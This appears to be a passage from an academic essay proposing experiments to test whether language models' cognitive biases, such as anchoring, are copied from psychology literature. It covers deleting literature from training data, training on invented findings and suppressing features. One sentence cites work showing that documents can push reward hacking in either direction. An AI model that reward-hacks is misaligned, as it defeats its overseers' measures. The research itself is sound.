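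Model A is recalling a result and Model B is following a script. Model C may have learned its behaviour from the same textbooks, but someone who uses it to value houses will get biased valuations wherever the bias came from. By this standard, the difference between copying a bias and having one is a matter of degree.

The origin of the effect still matters to a psychologist who wants to learn about people. If Model C anchors only because it learned the published finding, its behaviour is not independent evidence that people anchor, or of why they do. Even if Model C anchors on a wide range of questions, it may not use the same strategy as people. It might move every estimate 40% of the way towards the first number, while people adjust gradually from that number or retrieve facts that fit it.

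The idea of degree also weakens the claim that the two explanations are always equivalent. To always match a real process, a copied description would need enough detail to produce the right behaviour in every new situation. A model that could use such a description would be carrying out much the same process itself. A less complete description would leave gaps, and a test aimed at those gaps could distinguish it from the real process.

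### Changing what the model has learned

Researchers could go beyond observing a model's behaviour by changing the suspected cause of that behaviour. They could remove the relevant literature from the training text, teach a model an invented effect, or alter the activity inside a trained model.

One test would be to train two models on the same text, but remove all the literature on a particular effect, such as anchoring, from one model's training data. The literature would not be necessary for the effect if both models showed it equally, but it would be if only the model trained on the literature did.

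The removal would have to be very thorough, because Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models can learn a deleted passage from the near-duplicates and fragments that remain. Even a perfect deletion would leave ordinary examples of anchoring, such as people haggling over prices. An effect that survived could therefore come from imitating how people write or from how the network processes numbers.

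No published experiment appears to have removed the literature on a psychological effect in this way. Tice and colleagues came closest, because they controlled the first stage of training, but they varied the amount of text about AI behaviour, not about a psychological effect. An easier version of their approach would add many documents reporting that anchors push people's estimates away from the first number. If a model's anchoring then weakened or reversed on disguised tasks, its behaviour would depend at least partly on what it had read about the effect. If nothing changed, the new documents might have been too few to outweigh decades of earlier ones.

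Researchers could invent a finding that nobody has observed in people, such as that estimates rise when a question mentions a bird. One copy of a model would read made-up articles reporting this effect, a second would read made-up articles reporting that estimates fall, and a third would read similar articles with no finding. The researchers would then give all three copies ordinary requests for estimates that mention birds.

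Suppose that mentioning a bird raises the average estimate from 100 to 112 in the first copy and from 100 to 102 in the third. The articles then account for 10 of the 12 points, because mentioning a bird raises the third copy's estimates by 2 anyway. The second copy's estimates should move in the opposite direction, which would rule out the possibility that any article about birds and estimates raises them.

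The Pangolin experiment shows that a model can learn an invented behaviour from a description, and the work on reward hacking shows that documents can push behaviour in either direction. Neither used an invented finding about human psychology. An experiment that did would also show what a copied effect looks like, because researchers would know where the effect came from. They could measure how much of it remained when the task was disguised, how its size varied and whether the model could report it, then compare the results with those for anchoring. A close match would make copying a more plausible explanation of anchoring, but would not prove it.

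Barrie and Törnberg suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers could look for features that become active when a model reads about dissonance experiments, and suppress them while it takes part in one. If free choice then no longer increased the shift in ratings, the model's knowledge of the paradigm probably contributed to the original effect.

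Suppressing features can also damage a model's general abilities, so the researchers would need to suppress unrelated features of similar strength for comparison and check that the model still understood the essay and the rating scale. If the effect survived, the model might have stored its knowledge of the paradigm in features the researchers had missed. The causal tracing of anchoring did not address this problem, because it followed the influence of the number in the prompt and left the model's knowledge of anchoring experiments in place.
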